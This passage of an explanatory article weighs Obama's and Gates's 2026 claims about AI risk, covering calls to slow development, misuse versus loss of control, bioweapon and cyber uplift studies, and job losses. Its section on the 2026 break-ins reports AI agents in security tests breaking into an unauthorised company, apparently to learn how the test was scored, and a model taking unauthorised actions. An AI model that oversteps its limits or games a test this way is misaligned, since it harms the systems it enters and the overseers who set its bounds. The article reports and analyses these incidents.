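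Obama's statement about choices fits just as wide a range of views. It implies that a catastrophe is less likely if people choose well than if they choose badly, but it does not give either probability or the chance that people will choose well. Someone could have written his post while believing, to invent some numbers, that the risk is 1 percent after good choices and 50 percent after bad ones, and that there is only a one-in-five chance of good choices. That person's overall estimate would be about 40 percent (0.2 × 1 percent plus 0.8 × 50 percent). Someone who thinks bad choices would raise the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand could also have written it.

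Obama's view that the outcome depends on people's choices implies that they can still make them, so he evidently thinks people have not permanently lost control. He disagrees with Trump, who called the fears a hoax on the same day, and with anyone who expects AI to turn out well if governments leave it alone. But he was less specific about control than Kamala Harris, who wrote that day of guardrails "so that AI does not completely escape human control". Obama asked for laws to deal with "serious safety concerns", which could cover a runaway superintelligence, a man-made epidemic or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

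### Slowing down

Obama was "encouraged" that the leaders of the frontier labs agreed on the need to slow down, and called their agreement a first step. By 27 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all called for slower development, which Reuters described as "a rare show of unity".

Gates opposed a pause in 2023. That March, more than 1,000 technologists, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in work on more advanced AI. Fortune (2023) reported in May that Gates was "scared" of AI falling into the wrong hands but did not think anyone could simply pause the technology. By his August 2026 essay, he was willing to back a credible worldwide plan, though he did not expect one.

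He wrote this more than two weeks before the labs' agreement, so he wasn't commenting on it. But the agreement falls well short of what he asked for. It is voluntary and covers a handful of companies, all American or American-owned. His August interview with the New York Times, as reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, included his opinion of voluntary measures in general: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he said. "No, thanks!"

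Both men would like AI development to slow down, but Obama welcomes a partial slowdown as a beginning, while Gates's support depends on a worldwide plan. If the leading companies slow down, the companies behind them have less to copy, and governments find it easier to ask others to do the same. But a company that stays out of the agreement can use the time to catch up, and it may well be less careful than the ones that joined. Gates made a similar objection about criminals in 2023, and Trump and other opponents of regulation make it about China.

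Gates may be a little too pessimistic about a global plan. The United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to Reuters. That is far from a plan, but a plan would hardly be possible without a dialogue. Gates does expect China to cooperate on monitoring and record-keeping. He said on *Meet the Press* that the United States should make sure this happened and that "China will want to do this". He presumably thinks the incentives differ, because a country that watches for terrorists using its AI protects itself whatever other countries do, while a country that slows down alone falls behind.

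Gates's interest in monitoring also follows from how he ranks the dangers. Slowing development gives people time to prepare for future models but does little about what people can do with existing ones. If terrorists can already get serious help from AI, as Gates believes, slowing down comes too late to prevent that. It would be much more useful against superintelligence, so someone who ranked loss of control first would have reason to put more effort into a global plan, even one unlikely to succeed.

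Two companies have shown that a developer can pause training briefly without waiting for a global plan. Osmonbekov reported that OpenAI had stopped training its models twice in less than three months, and that Anthropic had temporarily stopped training some unreleased models. But both companies paused to deal with particular faults, which is easier for a company to accept than a long slowdown that lets its rivals overtake it.

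### Should the nearer danger come first?

Gates said on *Meet the Press* that "the thing that's urgent has to do with bad people using AI", not with "the AI going off on its own". Osmonbekov summarized Gates's view as misuse outweighing loss of control. But "urgent" is a different claim from "outweighs", because one danger can be closer than another without being more probable or more deadly. How soon people should start work on a danger also depends partly on how long the work will take.

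An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Suppose misuse is possible now, with a 2 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 100 million people, and a complete defence takes one year to build. Suppose also that loss of control is impossible for the next eight years but then has a 0.5 percent chance each year of killing all eight billion people, and a complete defence takes ten years to build. Misuse is the nearer danger, and once both are possible, it is four times as likely in any given year.

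Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths makes the two risks comparable. Each year without a defence against misuse adds 2 million expected deaths (2 percent of 100 million). Once loss of control has become possible, each year without a defence against it adds 40 million (0.5 percent of eight billion). If there is only one team and it can do only one job at a time, it has to choose which to do first.

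| Order of work | Expected deaths from misuse | Expected deaths from loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse first | 2 million (1 year exposed) | 120 million (years 8 to 11) | 122 million |
| Loss of control first | 22 million (11 years exposed) | 80 million (years 8 to 10) | 102 million |
| Both at once, with two teams | 2 million | 80 million | 82 million |

With these numbers, starting with the nearer and likelier danger gives the worst result, because it delays the ten-year job by a year. Gates's order, with misuse first, is better under other assumptions. If an attack would kill a billion people, the figure he used, each year without a defence against misuse adds 20 million expected deaths. The total is then 140 million expected deaths with misuse first and 300 million with loss of control first. His order is also better if loss of control is 20 years away, since one team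 could then finish both jobs in time. Two teams do at least as well as one in every version, which is a reason to doubt that the world should choose between the two dangers.

Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent chance that more than eight billion people die within ten years amounts to over 800 million expected deaths. A misuse attack that killed a billion people would need a probability of more than 80 percent over the same period to match it. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has a reliable way to measure this probability. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hubinger also considers current models low-risk, and so agrees with Gates that the danger is still ahead. But Hubinger, who is one of the people responsible for preventing this danger, thinks it could arrive within ten years, which is not very long-term.

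A better defence of Gates's ranking than imminence alone is that people can do useful work on a danger they can observe. Money spent now on safeguards against bioterrorism has a definite use, while much of the work on a future superintelligence might be wasted because researchers would have to guess what the machine will be like. This was a fairly strong argument for leaving loss of control until later, as long as AI systems did nothing that resembled it.

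### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had gone rogue during a security test and hacked into another company, "subverting human control", as Reuters put it. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic halted training after finding that its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a cybersecurity test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI's second pause, which Osmonbekov reported in late September, was to investigate how to prevent "rogue" behaviour, in which agents act outside the limits researchers have set.

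All this had happened or was under way when Gates said that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers" and can't be shut down. The July agents came close to meeting the first condition, since they got into computers that nobody had authorised them to enter. No terrorist or criminal directed them, so the incident is not a case of "bad people using AI". It looks more like the standard argument for loss of control, in which an agent pursues an ordinary goal (here, apparently, doing well in a test) in a harmful way that its operators did not intend.

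The case for ranking loss of control higher rests on more than one incident. Agents from two competing companies overstepped their limits within a few months, so a single programming mistake is an unlikely explanation. The companies took this seriously enough to interrupt training, even though doing so put them at some disadvantage. If Gates is right that AI will keep improving without limit, later agents will be better at breaking into systems and avoiding detection. Researchers also now have real cases to study, which weakens the argument that research on loss of control has to wait.

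The main reply is that the incidents did little harm. Reuters and Osmonbekov describe break-ins and unauthorised actions, but no deaths or injuries. These happened in security tests of how well the models could attack computers, so some of the aggression came from the task. People could still stop the systems, so this was not loss of control in the full sense. Unlike the agents, a criminal gang with the same tools would have had a reason to do real damage.

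That reply is correct about the harm, but it proves less about the risk. Airlines investigate near misses because the same error may kill people the next time. The damage in these cases may have been small largely because of the agents' goals. An agent that breaks into a company to find out how a test is scored has little reason to destroy anything, but one with a different goal might. It is also not very reassuring that operators could stop the agents once they knew about them, because an agent that is good at hiding would be harder to discover in time.

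Gates was literally right in September that no AI had both seized computers and become impossible to shut down. But he was wrong to speak as if only bad people made the problem urgent. His own remark in August, that the warning light for AI control was yellow or red, described the summer's events better. He could still be right to put misuse first, depending on whether AI already helps terrorists as much as he thinks.

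## Can AI already help a small group kill on a mass scale, as Gates says?

The most capable AI models can probably help someone with some scientific training make a known biological weapon, and AI has already made cyberattacks cheaper and more frequent. Gates makes the much stronger claim that AI can already help a terrorist kill hundreds of millions of people, but no published study or company safety report comes close to supporting that number.

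### What Gates claimed

- In August he told the New York Times that a few people with advanced AI might be enough to develop new pathogens, according to Weise, in *Bill Gates warns AI Is more dangerous than big tech will admit*. "The bad stuff thresholds are all being crossed," he said that week on a podcast, in GeekWire's *Bill Gates in his own words*.
- On 27 September, on *Meet the Press*, he called AI "certainly powerful enough to drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths", in the excerpt that Scribner quoted.
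- On 29 September, on *The Ezra Klein Show*, he dated the crossing of both the cyber and the "bio" threshold to early 2026, as Constantin reported, and said that AI already had the "ability to empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions". "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing," he added, in a remark that Osmonbekov quoted.
- On 4 December, in his letter to Congress, he warned of a "large-scale bioterrorism attack" and a wave of cyberattacks. The passages quoted by Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*, contain no death toll.

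Only Gates gave the figure of a billion deaths. Obama did not mention biological weapons, terrorists or any number of deaths in the parts of his fundraiser remarks and his post on X that news organisations quoted.

"Powerful enough" describes what AI could do, not how likely that is to happen. A lorry can kill dozens of people in a crowd, and millions of people drive one, but such attacks are rare because almost no driver wants to commit one. Gates's remark to Klein is stronger, since it is about what a terrorist could do with AI now. But an "ability" to kill hundreds of millions might mean that one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, or one in two. The chance of an attack depends on both that success rate and how many people try, and the published excerpts contain no estimate of either.

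Gates's comparison with nuclear weapons is wrong if he meant proven destructive power. An all-out nuclear war could also kill hundreds of millions of people, and governments have tested nuclear weapons and built thousands of them, while nobody is known to have started an epidemic with AI's help. The comparison is stronger if he meant access, because a copy of an AI model can spread like any other computer file. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the uranium and plutonium for them are scarce and fairly easy to guard.

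### Why a small group might manage it

Gates told Klein that only nation states used to be able to design a new pathogen, but that small groups can now do it with the latest AI tools. A small group usually can't hire specialists in many fields and give them years to solve problems together, as a state can, partly because each extra recruit might talk to the police. If an AI model can answer the questions those specialists would have answered, the group needs fewer people and attracts less attention.

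AI companies try to prevent this by training their models to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering what users ask. The filters have some effect. Gates complained to Klein that Anthropic had made them too strict on its Mythos and Fable models, so people with questions about cancer got a weaker model. But a company can't enforce its filters on an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can switch them off.

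Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may not be enough either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a research review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), gives the example of Evo 2, a model that works with genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses known to infect humans from the training data. Other researchers trained it further on such viruses and gave it a modest ability of the kind the developers had tried to prevent. The review also cites a survey that looked closely at 57 leading AI tools for biology and found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

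This reasoning is sound, but it is mostly about knowledge, and a biological attack also takes laboratory work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an attack needs three pieces of planning and two pieces of laboratory work. An untrained group has a 30 percent chance of getting each piece of planning right and a 10 percent chance with each piece of laboratory work, so its chance of getting everything right is about 1 in 3,700. If AI raised the chance for each piece of planning to 90 percent but didn't help with the laboratory work, the group's overall chance would be about 1 in 137.

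In this example, AI makes the group 27 times more dangerous, but the group still fails more than 99 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement about AI and bioterrorism arises because some people focus on the increase in danger and others on the high failure rate. Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on how many groups try and how much damage a successful attack would do.

### What the companies say about their own models

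OpenAI and Anthropic test their models against danger thresholds that they set themselves. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. In June 2025 its executives expected some of its next models to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). They meant help for novices, not necessarily new types of weapon. When OpenAI applied the label to a model that year, it said it was being cautious and had no "definitive evidence" that the model had this ability. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, has preserved the statement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the company was treating all three versions of that model as High, including the cheapest.

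Anthropic has two thresholds, and the difference matters for Gates's claim. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its model Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

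When Gates says that small groups can now make something "worse than smallpox", he is describing the higher threshold, CB-2, which Anthropic thinks its model has not reached. But the company has been less sure than this verdict suggests. It wrote that placing Mythos 5, the previous version, below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is the best support for Gates in either company's assessments, and Anthropic had a commercial reason not to write it. It concerns people with money and equipment, though, and few small groups have much of either. Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with an undergraduate's knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

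The tests behind these verdicts are fairly thin. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a critique of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, says Anthropic's conclusion depends mostly on human experts who tried the model and judged it inadequate. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. A group that small could easily miss something that a more patient or inventive user would find. Experts did report specific weaknesses in an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to a third-party summary, *CB Threat Models*, it favoured complicated methods over practical ones and was poor at telling workable plans from unworkable ones. A beginner who relied on such a model would have trouble noticing when it was wrong.

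It is unclear which "bio threshold" Gates says AI crossed early in 2026. OpenAI was already applying its High label in 2025, and Anthropic thought in September 2026 that its higher threshold had still not been crossed. Gates told Weise that the industry had ignored milestones it once said would call for more caution, such as AI that could produce bioweapon recipes. That criticism is unfair to OpenAI, which added tests and precautions when it expected its models to reach the High level, though Gates may reasonably think these were too weak.

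### What happened when researchers tested people

The companies' thresholds depend on uplift, the extra ability an AI tool gives someone over what they could do with other available tools. A model that recites facts from a textbook gives no uplift to a person who owns the textbook. To measure uplift, researchers give similar people the same task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results.

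The largest published trial in a real laboratory found no clear benefit from AI on the most important tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

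AI did help people get further before they failed. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 percent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect on this sort of work, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

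Someone who shares Gates's fears could point out that nine near-beginners finished the core tasks within eight weeks, five of them without any AI. They had no teacher, though they did have a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which terrorists would have to obtain unnoticed. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it can't show that Gates is wrong to say AI crossed the threshold in early 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that held those participants back.

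People gain much more from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports on novices who worked through eight sets of biology problems relevant to weapons, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who did not have AI, on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices did not get all the help they could have.

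Planning an attack is closer to what Gates has in mind than solving set problems. In a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) published the results in July in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The 139 people in the biological part had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Each imagined being a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without AI and improved it with AI the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

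To count as real uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. AI met this standard only for radiological weapons, not for biology, and Amazon retrained the model until it no longer did. Experts thought 19 percent of the AI-assisted biological plans contained instruction as good as an expert's. But by their lowest average estimate, such a plan had only a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties.

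Those results have limits too. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 2.6 percent is expert opinion. The budget was too small to represent a well-funded group, and Gupta and colleagues do not say how their model compares with Mythos. Even so, 2.6 percent is not reassuring if it is right and many people try.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial, from November 2026, that used newer models. The developer of one of them, Beam, asked twenty novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't measure how much either model helped, and the groups were too small for the difference between them to be meaningful. It does show that in late 2026 most novices still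 failed at this task with either model, though it tested only one virus.

Chan and colleagues say the pattern arises because AI mainly helps with digital tasks, while physical work remains a substantial barrier. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. The review also reports a dissenting analysis, which holds that others have overstated this barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a known virus. The dissenters may be right about accuracy. In one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model got 43.8 percent of the questions right, while virologists got 22.1 percent in their own specialities. But most of Hong's participants did not get through the work even with good answers, and nobody will know how much the barrier has shrunk until someone repeats that trial with the models of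 2026.

### From a virus to hundreds of millions of deaths

None of these studies tested anything on the scale of Gates's 100 million. The attackers in Amazon's study wanted 100 casualties, one-millionth of that number.

"Hundreds of millions" is a fair guess at how many people a very bad pandemic could kill. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 percent of everyone alive, and the same share of today's population would be more than 200 million. But Gates's claim also needs evidence that a small group with AI could start such a pandemic.

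To make a weapon that no state has made before, the group would need AI to design a new human pathogen. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing one that then worked in the laboratory. The closest result is 16 working viruses, designed by AI, that infect only bacteria, and later research suggests that such designs stay close to known ones. The lack of a published success is weak evidence that AI can't do this, because a responsible scientist would not attempt it and anyone else who managed it would keep quiet. But a pathogen must combine several properties to cause a disaster, and being new does not give it any of them. A group could not easily find out beforehand whether its pathogen had them all.

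Copying a known pathogen is easier, but the older obstacles of materials, production and intent still apply. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. Its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed, and it turned to nerve gas, killing more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum's failure shows that resources and intent are not enough, but that is less reassuring than it used to be, because a good AI tutor might have caught some of the cult's mistakes.

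The deadliest biological attack in recent American history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people and did not involve AI. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the letters. Chan and colleagues warn that safeguards on AI models do little to stop insiders like this, who already have the skill and the access. They think a lone amateur gains mostly information from AI, while an organised group can pool its members' skills to act on that information. The small groups Gates talks about are therefore the more worrying case.

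The heads of the AI companies have made a weaker public claim than Gates's. In June 2026 several of them, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, asked Congress in a letter for compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA. According to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, they warned that AI makes it "too easy to design and create bioweapons". But the letter itself describes only "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers will erode and calls the evidence "genuinely mixed", according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*.

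In this letter, the executives asked Congress to act on bioweapons, so they had every reason to make the danger sound serious. Gates might answer, as he has before, that executives play down the dangers in public to protect their fundraising, but that would explain silence better than it explains the letter. Gates may have seen unpublished test results. Without them, his December wording is much easier to defend than what he told Klein, because a "large-scale" attack could kill far fewer than hundreds of millions of people and still be worse than any terrorist attack in history.

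### The cyber threshold

Gates's claim is better supported for cyberattacks. He told Klein that AI had crossed this threshold, citing models that find security flaws in code people had been checking for more than 20 years, and named the releases that led up to Anthropic's Mythos. The date roughly fits Osmonbekov's report that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because of its ability to launch cyberattacks.

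In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 could find flaws and parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself, although some of OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test that month. In September, OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale for cyber risk. By that measure, Gates was a few months early, but he was right by the time he spoke to Klein.

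On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to better models from illicit resellers. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

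Figures from Japan suggest how large the rise may be. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reported that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is at least seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the attacks are thought to involve AI, but it is hard to tell from a break-in whether the intruder used it, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share that did.

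The description "not new in kind" should reassure anyone who feared unstoppable attacks, and it counts against the idea that criminals now have powers like a state's. It is less reassuring for a small hospital or a town council. If nearly all the attacks succeed against people who neglect ordinary precautions, and attacks become cheap enough to try on everyone, many organisations that were once not worth a criminal's time become targets. Gates's prediction of a newsworthy attack every week could therefore come true just through more attacks of the existing kinds.

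AI has also raised the number of known software flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. If these figures are right, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400.

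Most people who look for software flaws want to fix them, so the rise in discoveries should eventually make software safer. How soon depends on who writes the fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Small volunteer projects can't work at that speed. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. By VulnCheck's count, the list had 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November). Some of the 4,866 may be trivial, and some may have been fixed without anyone recording it.

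An episode in October tested the fear that attackers would exploit software flaws faster than defenders could fix them. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, and word leaked before the fixes were ready. PHP then rushed them out, as The Next Web (October 2026) described in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy computers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK (October 2026) in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Defenders seem to have been quick enough that time, but many experts were watching and large sites temporarily limited access, and a flaw in an obscure program would get much less attention.

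Gates also told Klein that AI could power a crippling cyberattack, and wanted safeguards to stop people from using today's systems to shut down economies or kill millions. Nothing in the autumn's figures is on that scale. A cyberattack doesn't spread from person to person like a disease. It kills indirectly, by stopping something people depend on, such as a hospital's equipment or a city's electricity in winter, and engineers can usually restore the service before very many people die. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, December 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*). Attackers are evidently trying the sort of target Gates worries about, but an attempted attack on a power company is far less serious than the collapse of an economy.

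## What do they say about jobs, and does the evidence agree?

Gates predicts that AI will permanently remove many of today's jobs within about a decade, and Obama wants his party to plan for the possibility. Economists have not found job losses across the American economy so far. Some have found that fewer young people are entering the occupations where AI is most useful, but they disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

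### How Gates thinks the jobs will go

In his August essay, also published in Italian as *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali* (Gates, 2026), Gates argues that Americans who left farming found work in offices because the new jobs needed human thought, which machines could not supply. ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI can "replace and exceed human cognition". If a technology can do both the old job and the new one, a displaced worker has no other work to move into. According to Weise, Gates told the New York Times that mass job losses were inevitable unless someone addressed them, because no industry would be left to take in another's workers.

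Competition then forces companies to adopt AI faster, in what Gates calls a "vicious cycle" (quoted in HCAMag's *Bill Gates calls for human-reserved jobs as AI reshapes work*). One company adopts AI and uses the savings to cut its prices. Its rivals have to follow or lose customers, and if they all refuse, a start-up will do it instead. An employer who would rather keep a worker at $20 an hour may not be able to afford it once a competitor has a robot that costs $10.

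The last step is reliability, because somebody has to check AI's work as long as it makes mistakes. Gates expects the biggest change for workers when its output is nearly free of errors, since companies can then let it run unsupervised and will have a strong financial incentive to do so.

An example with invented numbers shows why this step matters. Suppose a bank employs 100 people to assess loan applications. AI starts drafting the decisions, which lets each person handle twice as many, and the bank cuts its fees. If applications then rise by 50 percent, the bank needs 75 assessors. If they triple, it needs 150. But once nobody has to check the decisions, it needs no assessors, however many people apply. Gates expects cheaper software to create enough new demand to soften the losses among software engineers, provided people remain better at parts of the work, such as design.

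CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026) reports that Gates thinks AI will transform law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing "over the course of a decade rather than a few generations". Personal computers took 20 years to change office work significantly, because programmers had to write the software, prices had to fall and people had to learn to use the machines. AI runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. Pringle (2026) reported in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* that customer support, software engineering and paralegal work will go first, and that robots will start competing for construction and hospitality jobs by 2030.

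The prediction about robots is the most doubtful part of this timetable. Mills (2026) argued in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future* that people who invent technology are generally bad at predicting what it will do. Gates's premature 2015 forecast of fruit-picking robots supports this claim.

To convey the scale, Gates recalled 1933, when US unemployment was about 25 percent. He wrote that AI might not push it that high. But he argued that jobs came back after the Depression when demand and investment recovered, and that jobs lost to AI will not come back with an upturn. Readers could easily think he predicted more. According to the summary line on Fried's December article, he told the country to prepare for "Depression-scale job losses", but in the article itself he was referring to the scale of the government's response to the Depression.

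Gates worries most about young people. He thinks entry-level and mid-level jobs are most at risk, and that most of the new jobs will need skills that take many years to learn. This is a marked change from the summer of 2025. Commenting then on fears that AI was taking opportunities from young workers, he said higher productivity could free people for things like smaller school classes and longer holidays, "so it's not a bad thing" (Fortune, 2025).

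He does not say that mass displacement has started. According to Constantin, he told Ezra Klein in September that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. Nobody keeps such a count, but the claim is plausible, given how many people are building data centres. In December he told Congress that the effect on jobs was still relatively small, but that "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late", as Marsano reported. His case is mostly a forecast, and he admits that current employment figures do not yet show what he fears.

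### Obama's question, and his administration's answer in 2016

Obama has not predicted how many jobs AI will eliminate. According to the transcript Fortune quoted, he told Democrats at the September fundraiser to work out "what does it mean if there's going to be job displacement", and to answer two questions in their programme: "Where is that going to hit? How are we going to respond?" By saying "if", he committed himself to very little, but he was right to ask "where", because national unemployment can stay low while one town or trade suffers severe job losses.

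He was less guarded in 2025, when he said that much routine programming work would disappear and shared Dario Amodei's warning about office jobs. Amodei had said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

In December 2016, Obama's White House published a report on the economy that gave two estimates of the share of American jobs at risk from automation over the next decade or two. Two Oxford researchers who rated whole occupations put it at 47 percent. Other researchers looked at the tasks within each job, found that most jobs include something hard to automate, and put it at 9 percent. The president's economic advisers added that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than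 $40. They thought self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs.

Ten years later, nowhere near 47 percent of jobs have disappeared. Unemployment was a little under 5 percent when the report came out and 4.1 percent in July 2026, a figure the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited in a reply to Gates. People still drive nearly all the country's lorries. This does not quite refute the estimates, because they described what machines might be able to do, and the "two decades" run until 2036.

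The advisers were more clearly wrong about who would be affected first. They expected automation to threaten mainly low-paid jobs, but language models turned out to be best at desk work, much of which pays well and requires a degree. In the ranking of occupations by AI exposure that Stanford economists now use, graduates make up no more than 35 percent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Some lower-paid office workers, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, are also fairly exposed. Still, a government that had planned around the 2016 figures might have prepared help for lorry drivers but none for junior programmers. Anyone who answers Obama's question today could make a similar mistake.

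### The study Gates relies on

In his essay, Gates supported his claim about young workers with a link to the November 2025 version of a study from Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have since extended their study to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). The title refers to the birds that miners took underground because gas would affect them first.

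The economists used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million Americans. They followed the same set of firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with and divided them into five groups. *AI and Labor Market Trends*, a set of slides by one of the economists (Chandar, 2026), lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed.

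The main result concerns workers aged 22 to 25. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the three least exposed. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the least exposed. The same calculation gave 15 percent a year earlier.

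The 19 percent gap combines an 11 percent fall in employment of young people in exposed jobs with growth elsewhere. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study were 13 percent and then 16 percent, but those came from a different calculation, so the three figures don't show a trend.

Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay had hardly changed. The declines were in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI to help with their own work. Young workers may be more affected because language models can supply textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained over years on the job.

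Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread displacement, which fits what Gates told Klein and Congress. Gates also described the age pattern correctly. But he wrote that AI was already having a moderate effect on office jobs, and the economists do not go that far. On whether AI caused the gap, they wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that "we cannot yet answer that question definitively."

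### Is AI the cause?

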